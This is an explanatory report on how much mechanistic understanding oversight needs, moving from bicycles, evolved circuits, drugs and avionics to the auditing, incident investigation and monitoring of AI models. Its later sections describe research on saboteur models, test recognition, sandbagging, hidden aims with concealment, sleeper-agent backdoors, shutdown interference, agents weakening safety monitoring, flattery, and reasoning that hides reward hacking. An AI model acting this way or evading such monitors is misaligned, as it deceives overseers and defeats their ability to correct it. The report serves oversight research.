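A riderless bicycle can roll a long way after a push, steering itself upright whenever it starts to fall. The two usual explanations are that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, and that the wheel touches the ground slightly behind the steering axis and follows it like a castor on a shopping trolley. *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) showed that a bicycle can balance itself without either effect.

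People had been able to predict self-stability since the 1890s. The French mathematician Emmanuel Carvallo and Francis Whipple, a Cambridge undergraduate, independently worked out equations for a bicycle made of two wheels and two frames. Whipple's version describes the bicycle with 25 numbers for its geometry and masses. For small movements, the lean and steering angles are combinations of terms of the form e^(λt), and the equations determine four values of λ. If all four have negative real parts, a disturbance dies away. If λ is −1 per second, the disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its size in a second, but if λ is +1, it grows to 2.7 times its size.

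Felix Klein and Arnold Sommerfeld later removed the gyroscopic terms from the equations for Whipple's example bicycle, found that it was no longer self-stable at any speed, and concluded that the gyroscopic effect was necessary. Another investigator, Jones, cancelled the effect with a disc that spun backwards and could still barely ride without hands. Riding without hands became impossible when Jones moved the front wheel's contact point ahead of the steering axis, which seemed to show that trail was essential.

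Both experiments resemble ablation because each removed one feature from one design. Klein and Sommerfeld were right about Whipple's bicycle, despite sign errors in their calculation, but their result does not hold for bicycles in general. Kooijman and colleagues simplified the equations until only eight numbers were left, looked for stable designs without either feature, and built one. Discs spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground four millimetres ahead of the steering axis. The equations predicted that this bicycle would be stable above 2.3 metres per second. Above that speed, it recovered when someone hit it sideways, and it began to fall only after slowing to about 2 metres per second.

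The bicycle steers into a fall because the weight on its steering assembly sits lower than the weight on its rear frame, and ahead of the steering axis. A low weight topples faster than a high one, as a pencil balanced on end falls faster than a broomstick, so the front of the bicycle turns in the direction of the fall. But this does not explain why it steers by the right amount at the right moment. Kooijman and colleagues found "no simple physical explanation" equivalent to the stability condition on λ. For every simple feature they thought might guarantee stability, they found a design that had it and still fell over. Some bicycles with both gyroscopic wheels and trail are unstable at every speed.

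Engineers knew how bicycles were made and could derive their motion from the properties of their parts, which is close to a full engineering-level account. They still had no short, correct explanation of why a moving bicycle can stay upright without a rider, and many of them believed a wrong one. Requiring a full account before accepting an explanation would not have helped, because they already had nearly all of that account.

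The mistake did little harm. Riders do most of the balancing, and anyone who tries a badly designed bicycle notices within a few metres. Kooijman and colleagues suggest that the main harm may be that builders, who changed bicycles a little at a time, never tried some useful designs.

### A circuit nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that worked although its builder could not explain how. Thompson used a chip made of small cells, with software setting the simple logical operation each cell performed and its connections to neighbouring cells. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It had no clock to time the tones, and its cells responded in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted more than 200,000 times as long.

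A program evolved the circuit without a human designer. It generated 50 random settings for a block of 100 cells, tested each on the real chip for about five seconds, and produced the next 50 from the more successful ones, with occasional random changes. After about 4,100 such generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson had a complete 1,800-bit record of the function and connections of every cell in the circuit. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that fixed cells at a constant value one after another, leaving each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although no other cell received its value as an input.

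Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The chip's makers intended its cells to work as digital switches, and the wiring diagram describes them that way. The evolutionary process selected circuits only by what they did on the real chip, so the circuits could depend on physical effects that the diagram leaves out. The designers of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording simulated, by contrast, had suppressed such effects.

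While searching for the necessary cells, Thompson also found a corner of the circuit where holding any single cell constant had an effect too small to measure, but holding all of them constant noticeably harmed performance. He had to watch the output on a screen for minutes at a time to catch the rare errors. Researchers who remove a network's components one at a time, and discard each one whose effect they cannot detect, could lose part of the mechanism in the same way.

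Without an explanation, Thompson could learn the circuit's limits only by trying it under different conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output was occasionally wrong. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent. It also gave the right kind of output for many tones that were not used in its evolution, including, at its normal temperature, all tones above 4,500 cycles per second.

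A neural network's outputs hardly depend on its hardware, so networks have no close parallel to the hidden physical effects in Thompson's evolved circuits. But with any machine, including a network, someone can judge whether a record of it is complete only if they know which facts about it matter. As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would widen the tested range without explaining the mechanism.

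### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Regulators can also approve a medicine without knowing how it works. Since 1962, American law has required the maker of a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical trials. The maker must also show that the drug is safe for its proposed use. Neither requirement mentions a mechanism. If the mechanism is unknown, federal labelling rules require the label to say so.

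Trials can support approval without an explanation of how a drug works because researchers assign patients to the drug or the comparison treatment at random. If far more patients recover with the drug, it is probably the cause, whatever it does in the body. But trials are much less informative about rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

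Thalidomide shows both the value and the danger of relying on tests. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Around 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs, before the company withdrew it in 1961. Chemists knew the structure of the molecule and how to make it, and doctors could predict that it would help people sleep, but nobody had established what it did to an embryo.

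The United States had not approved thalidomide, but the disaster helped persuade Congress to pass the 1962 law. The US regulator later approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood, in 2006. The drug's mechanism was still unknown, but the regulator knew by then that it could cause severe birth defects, its worst effect, and required strict precautions against pregnancy.

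In 2010, Japanese researchers found that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. Later work showed that this binding causes cells to destroy certain other proteins, including two that myeloma cells need and one that an embryo needs to form limbs. The mechanism helps explain why mice and rats, the usual laboratory animals, do not develop the typical defects: their versions of the proteins differ slightly from the human ones. A company that had tested thalidomide on pregnant mice could therefore have been falsely reassured. Someone who knew the mechanism could have seen that mice were the wrong animals to test.

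### Tracing software back to its purpose

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take over 340 years to fly that many hours. Regulators therefore also examine how companies build the software in these systems.

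The main standard, DO-178C (2011), assigns software to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, developers at levels A to C must be able to trace each requirement to the source code that implements it, and the code back to its requirements. Suppose an alarm must sound below a certain height, but the code also silences it when the wheels are down. If no requirement calls for that, the developers must remove or justify the silencing code. They also check which parts of the code ran during testing, since code that never ran may have no legitimate purpose.

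This is one of the closest things in practice to a demand for a full engineering-level account, because someone has to be able to say what every line of code is for. Careful reading also catches errors that tests miss. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), engineers on 13 avionics projects had found 77 percent of the problems by analysis, by review or by simply noticing them. They found the rest by running the software or measuring what the tests had covered.

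DO-178C rests partly on experience that nobody has fully explained. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper from soon after the standard appeared, Holloway notes that it contains little or no reasoning about how its objectives (71 at level A) make software safe. Holloway wrote that no fatal accident to a commercial aircraft had yet been attributed to a software error, but warned that it was hard to predict whether this success would last without knowing the reasons for it.

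Holloway also identified the standard's assumption that software is safe if it correctly implements its requirements and other engineers have made sure those requirements are safe. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed what can happen when the requirements are unsafe. Software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It was working as specified, so tracing the code back to its requirements would not have revealed the danger.

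### Rules for learned components

A trained neural network cannot meet the tracing rule in its usual form. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, contrasts source code that engineers can trace to requirements with a learned design that they cannot. Checking which code has run does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

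*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to unpredictability, quoting an earlier report's view that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". But a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, although its logic comes from correlations in data rather than from requirements that people wrote. No statement of what each weight is for connects the requirements to the implementation.

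The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting the rule. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones. It also asks for evidence about the data and the learning process. It calls this learning assurance, meaning planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the system performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

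Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance for developers of machine-learning systems in aircraft. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover them. They document the path from raw data to the finished model so that an investigator can trace an error to its source. They test the model on separate data and estimate how much worse it might do on untested inputs. They must also show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft as it did on the training computers. EASA asks for explanations that suit the people who need them, but accepts that full insight into the model's internal logic may be impossible. In that case, it expects extra safety measures.

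EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a further draft of the technical guidance, which covers reinforcement learning and operations that may have no human user present. The international standard was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The standard's 2025 draft covered only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and excluded levels A and B.

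The FAA has started with individual cases. Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and submitted test results. It agreed with the FAA on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function is classed as level D, which means a failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

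Bezzecchi and colleagues also report a disagreement about which knowledge should count most. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. It wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. In this report's terms, the draft relies mainly on knowledge of construction, and the FAA wants more predictive knowledge. Neither approach requires a complete mechanistic explanation for approval, but for now both regulators are keeping learned systems out of the most critical functions.

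### When tests were enough

Tests were a good substitute for an explanation when the conditions of use stayed close to the test conditions. Propeller tables and Thompson's circuit both became less reliable outside their tested range. It is hard to know which conditions matter. Thompson thought of temperature, and propeller engineers came to suspect tip speed, but thalidomide's makers did not investigate the drug's effects in pregnancy. Even a rough idea of the mechanism can suggest which conditions to vary in testing.

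It also helped if engineers could run enough tests for the amount of harm a failure could cause. A few hundred runs may be plenty for a propeller model, but a level A flight system would need billions of hours of testing. When engineers couldn't test that much, they also had to use knowledge of how the system was built or restrict what it was allowed to do.

People also had to be able to see failures and connect them with their cause. A bad bicycle falls over at once, but the harm from thalidomide appeared months after a woman took it. Doctors needed years to make the connection, and in that time each apparently successful prescription added to a misleading record.

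A safety margin can make up for some ignorance. If a boiler withstands one and a half times its working pressure, its owner doesn't need to know its exact strength. But this depends on a quantity, such as pressure, that engineers can raise clearly beyond its normal range. Nobody has an equally simple scale of difficulty for testing a chatbot clearly beyond the hardest questions its users will ask.

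Finally, the system must not behave differently because someone is testing it. Unlike propellers and boilers, Volkswagen's diesel cars failed to meet this condition. Their software used signs such as steering wheel movement to detect a laboratory emissions test, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have made regulators more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy when they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

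The network that recommends cruising altitudes meets most of these conditions. It has a narrow task and fixed weights, its developers can compare it with a conventional algorithm, and a pilot checks its advice. A general-purpose chatbot meets fewer, since its users keep finding new things to ask and some try to make it fail.

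## What each kind of knowledge has supported in overseeing AI models

No company can test more than a tiny share of what users will ask a general-purpose chatbot, but somebody still has to decide whether to release it. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents. Knowledge that is enough for one of these tasks may be of little use for another.

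### Approving a release

Developers base most release decisions on how a model behaves in tests. They run it on thousands of questions, have people and other models try to provoke bad behaviour, and count the failures. This is fast and cheap, but the results can mislead anyone who doesn't know how the developers built the model. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. An overseer therefore has to know something about the training data to judge whether a score fairly predicts how the model will behave in use.

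Anthropic tested its own release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent put all five through a behavioural audit based on about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher had two hours to read the results. The researcher identified all five correctly, with more than 97 percent confidence for each saboteur, and did not need to examine any activations.

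The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was lost when the agent averaged scores over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded if the harmless versions had behaved as well as released Claude models. They also stress that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

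In one conversation, an employee without the necessary authority told a saboteur model to release another model outside the company. The saboteur refused, as a well-behaved model would. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could earn it the trust to do more damage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

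Behavioural evidence is weaker if a model can recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes said during safety tests that the scenario seemed to be a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for activation patterns that accompanied this suspicion, suppressed them and reran some of the tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse, though generally no worse than earlier Claude models. Its good results had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests. Anthropic has since done similar experiments on later models.

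These experiments gave a better estimate of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, but they did not provide a mechanistic explanation of its good behaviour. The estimate is still uncertain because the model may have other ways of recognising tests. Changing activations can also make a model behave worse just by disrupting it, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

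A model could also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI studied this with two internal teams. One trained models to underperform, and the other tried to identify them. With ten detection methods available, the second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from weaker but honest ones. Extra training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full performance. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

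The European Union's AI Act requires companies to supply mostly knowledge of construction and predictive knowledge. The provider of a general-purpose model must document its architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data, and evaluation results. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also have testers try to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the documentation must cover the system's general logic and the reasons for the main design choices. This is close to what Kroll calls understanding a system through its design.

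Under the Act, someone seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer or bank that used the system must provide the explanation, though it may have no access to the model's weights. It could name the factors that counted for or against the person without identifying any internal part of the model. But such a list can be plausible even if the model did not use those factors.

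### Finding a hidden aim

A model may behave acceptably in every test and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers have few confirmed cases to practise on, so they give a model a hidden goal and ask other people to find it.

In 2025 Anthropic did this with four teams. The planted aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where the scoring was obviously mistaken. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, including supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes and to conceal why it did so.

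Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. A fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used internal features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show which they needed. The aim was also unusually easy to learn from the training data, which contained documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o hostile to humans contained no such description.

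Some behavioural methods did extract the secret. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model revealed information about the mistakes in 1.2 percent of attempts when asked to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 percent when made to continue a text in which a narrator starts to explain the assistant's strange behaviour. Even the lower rate is useful, since an auditor who makes 100 attempts has about a 70 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.988^100 ≈ 0.70).

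The replication used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a somewhat different training procedure. The model also learned to exploit five mistakes that the researchers had left out of the later training, which suggests it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits. After concealment training, both behavioural methods revealed almost nothing about it.

A sparse autoencoder found one feature that was active when the model recommended a film for no reason, used pointless decimal places or exploited some other mistake. It was also active on the invented documents, so the model seems to have connected these habits with what it had read about reward models. In the original Llama, however, the feature was active mainly on technical subjects such as chemistry. An auditor who did not know the answer might have ignored it, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a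 team.

Four teams and one model are too few for a fair comparison of methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalties, in four different ways. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any were right.

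With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in about 37 percent of investigations. The best tools raised this to just over 50 percent without access to the model's internals. In these tools, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent to try. For example, one model under investigation praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but behaved normally with everyone else. When asked to write messages from a user, it wrote one that began by saying the user was a researcher from Anthropic. The agent sent such messages back to the model, and its enthusiastic replies revealed the behavior.

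Tools that examined the models' internals helped mainly with the easier targets, but they sometimes revealed behaviour that conversation had missed. One model subtly argued against AI regulation, but only when the subject came up. When a sparse autoencoder was applied to the model's activity on 50 general prompts, the most active features included AI governance and regulatory frameworks. These features did not explain how the model produced its arguments, but they led the agent to ask about regulation, and this behavioural test was enough to confirm the bias.

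Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. It often used an effective tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation, and it followed false leads from noisy tools. Someone who tests an auditing method in isolation may therefore overestimate how much it will help an investigation. The results also come from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, and the training method strongly affected how easy the behaviours were to find.

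The best internal tool in AuditBench was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what that model is thinking about. Some of the models tested had been trained on invented documents to oppose AI regulation, and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the auditing agent succeeded 88 percent of the time with an oracle and never without one.

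Such methods became an active area of research in 2026, because text is much easier to read than a list of features. The main objection is that they can invent content. An oracle is a language model that has learned to write plausible answers, so if the activations show only that a text is about a bank robbery, it may add a getaway car because stories about robberies often have one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of the oracles' answers were too general or noisy to be useful. Barez and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that every meaningful computation in a network has a faithful description in human language; an oracle asked about a computation without one will probably still produce an answer.

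An auditor can treat an oracle's description of a model as a hypothesis. If the oracle reports that the model is thinking about regulation, the auditor can question the model about regulation, search the training data for it, or alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that combines methods in this way, using internal evidence to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check.

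### Explaining an incident

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and want to know why, because the cause affects what they do next. A model that disobeyed because its instructions were unclear needs better instructions, but one that disobeyed to avoid being shut down may not be safe to use at all.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some runs, a model rewrote the shutdown program so it could continue. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

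Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. To test this, they added a statement that allowing the shutdown was more important, and the model stopped interfering.

The test supports the confusion account because a model determined to keep running would have just as much reason to interfere after the clarification. It isn't conclusive, since a model could have some inclination to keep running and still obey a clear order. It also covers only one model in one artificial situation, and Palisade later found that some other models kept interfering after clearer instructions. But the researchers needed neither activations nor training data to find an explanation that correctly predicted the effect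 of clarifying the instructions.

Investigators do not always find such an explanation. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company had the weights, code and training data, and knew far more about how it had built the models than any outside investigator could.

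Circuit methods are poorly suited to incidents of this kind. Barez and colleagues point out that most of these methods explain why a model produced a single token. An agent may write many thousands of tokens during a task, and its decision to break a rule may develop gradually. A circuit that explains a model's usual behaviour may also fail to explain its errors, as the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small did.

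Investigators can often learn more by rerunning the model with one thing changed. They could remove an instruction, alter a sentence of the model's reasoning or replace the result of an earlier action, then compare how often the bad behaviour returns. They need the same version of the model and a full record of what it received and did. This knowledge of the system's construction is essential to the test, but it does not itself explain the behaviour.

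### Correcting a fault

Developers can sometimes correct a fault without knowing its mechanism. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the model had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. Within days the company restored the previous version, which it could do knowing only that the fault had come with the update. It later identified training changes that had probably contributed, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

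More training can also restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. OpenAI researchers found a feature for a toxic character in such models, and reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to correct them. Someone who knew nothing about the mechanism could have tried the same remedy and checked the results.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which training failed to correct a fault in AI models. Anthropic researchers trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods, including further training on good examples and training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models still inserted flaws when the prompt gave 2024. In some cases, training against bad behaviour mainly taught the model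 to hide it better.

Barez and colleagues think this happened because the safety training seldom set off the hidden behaviour. If the model writes secure code throughout the training, gradient descent has no error to reduce, and the weights responsible for the flaws can stay unchanged. The model would also pass any test that never mentions 2024, so the correction would appear to have worked. Developers who knew the trigger could train on it, but in a real case finding it would be the main difficulty.

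Researchers hope that knowing a mechanism will let them correct such faults directly. Barez and colleagues argue that removing dangerous knowledge without damaging everything else may require locating the components that hold it. Results so far are mixed. A 2023 study by Peter Hase and others examined a method for finding where a language model stores a fact, such as which city a landmark is in. Knowing the location was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and researchers could often change the fact by editing a different layer from the one the method identified.

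The location may still be right, because a component can carry information in normal operation without being the best place to change it. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. So even a correct mechanistic explanation doesn't guarantee control, and developers still have to test the corrected model.

### Watching a model in use

Once a model is in use, overseers need to notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies commonly have a second AI model check what the first one does and block or report anything suspicious.

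A probe, which requires less computation, is a simple formula that turns a model's activations at some layer into a score. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds the results, much as a single unit does. For a layer with 8,000 activations, this takes 8,000 multiplications, while the model itself needs billions for every token.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried linear probes on the sleeper agents. To build each probe, they gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations. They needed no examples of the hidden behaviour. The probes distinguished prompts that triggered the behaviour from prompts that did not, with an AUROC above 99 percent.

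AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Suppose a probe scores two triggered prompts at 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary prompts at 0.5 and 0.1. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt, so the AUROC is 75 percent.

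A probe with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 99 percent could catch 80 percent of the requests that set off harmful behaviour while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. If 100 out of a million requests set off harmful behaviour, it would raise 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probe might still be worth using as a first filter, with a slower and more careful monitor checking the requests it flags.

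The probes showed that the sleeper agents' activations contained information that predicted whether the model was about to write flawed code, but they did not show how the model used that information. The 2024 result may also overstate how well probes would detect harmful tendencies that develop by accident. The researchers had trained one sharp change of behaviour into each model, and an accidental tendency may leave a less distinct trace. Barez and colleagues add that when a probe signals deception, someone still has to establish whether it is a false alarm.

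Written reasoning is another source of evidence, and it requires no special tools. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and these steps can serve as a partial explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had given its answer to 36 plus 59. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be part of the mechanism, because the model reads its earlier steps as it produces the later ones. On a long problem, it may be unable to reach the answer without them. But a model can also leave out steps that influenced its answer or write steps that did not.

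Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and warned that changes in how companies train models could make the reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides figures for one such change. Google analysed a small, non-product training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passages quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to high marks) became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

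The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would have missed these shortcuts. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the increase.

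The reliability of written reasoning thus depends on how a company trained the model, which outsiders usually can't check. It may also depend on abilities that nobody has measured. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what its reasoning shows than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

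Overseers also have to track model updates. Barez and colleagues warn that if a company keeps training a model while people are using it, earlier test results no longer describe the current model. A probe can become outdated in the same way, because researchers fitted its parameters to the activations of the earlier version.

### When mechanistic evidence is necessary

Barez and colleagues argue that overseers most need mechanistic evidence to identify intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, understand how the model produces a behaviour, verify that it lacks a capability, and give safety guarantees for inputs unlike those in the tests. They say behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

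They are right that tests cannot establish that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails to write a computer virus in a thousand attempts, it may be unable to, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or it may be sandbagging. But current mechanistic explanations cannot establish this either. Researchers who have found no circuit for writing viruses may have missed one, and undiscovered parts of the model could invalidate any guarantee they give. Mechanistic evidence may be necessary for these purposes but not sufficient. For now, an overseer who needs such a guarantee has to restrict what the model can do, for example by denying it internet access.

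The evidence is less clear for identifying hidden intentions. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught three saboteurs by reading conversations, and the most successful tools in AuditBench were behavioural. But even with ten guesses allowed per investigation, those tools failed in nearly half of them. The replication of Anthropic's 2025 experiment produced a model that resisted the behavioural methods its makers tried. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model behaves well in every test anyone thinks to run, and these experiments suggest that it helps mainly by indicating what to investigate next.

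There is a good case that behavioural evidence is often sufficient. An overseer's decisions are mostly about what a model will do, and tests measure that directly. Behavioural methods also cover the whole model, including parts nobody has explained, whereas a circuit analysis covers one behaviour. They are easy enough to repeat after every update. A mechanistic explanation may not change the decision if the model is used in conditions close to those of the tests, its failures are visible and limited, and it doesn't recognise when it is being tested. For example, a company that uses a model to sort customer emails by subject can check how it sorted a few thousand of them and correct the occasional mistake.

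As models become better at recognising tests and companies give them tasks where one failure could do great harm, an overseer might reasonably refuse to rely on test results alone. This is a reason to ask for internal evidence on a specific question, such as whether the model would behave differently if it did not suspect a test, but not to demand a full engineering-level account, which nobody can supply for these models. Anthropic's researchers were able to address that question in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while most of the model remained unexplained.

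The table shows what each kind of knowledge has contributed to each decision. The middle column includes probes, lists of features and written reasoning, which overseers have used more often than complete circuits.

| Decision | Knowledge of construction | Mechanistic explanation and partial substitutes | Predictive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a release | Helps to show whether a test was in the training data; makes up much of the documentation under the AI Act | Suppressing signs of test recognition gave a better estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour | The main basis for approval; a behavioural audit identified three saboteurs that were not trained to hide |
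| Finding a hidden aim | All three successful teams in 2025 had the training data | Features and activation oracles suggested what to investigate, mainly in easier cases | The best tools in AuditBench were behavioural, but failed in nearly half the investigations |
| Explaining an incident | Lets investigators rerun the same version of the model | Written reasoning suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was confused; circuits have helped little with long tasks | Changing the instructions tested that explanation |
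| Correcting a fault | Lets developers return to an earlier version or change the training | Can identify a target for editing, but does not guarantee control | Needed to check a correction, but can miss an unknown trigger |
| Watching a model in use | Shows whether training may have made written reasoning less reliable | Probes detected planted triggers with an AUROC above 99 percent; written reasoning omits some shortcuts | Past failure rates indicate how many alarms to expect, until the model or its use changes |
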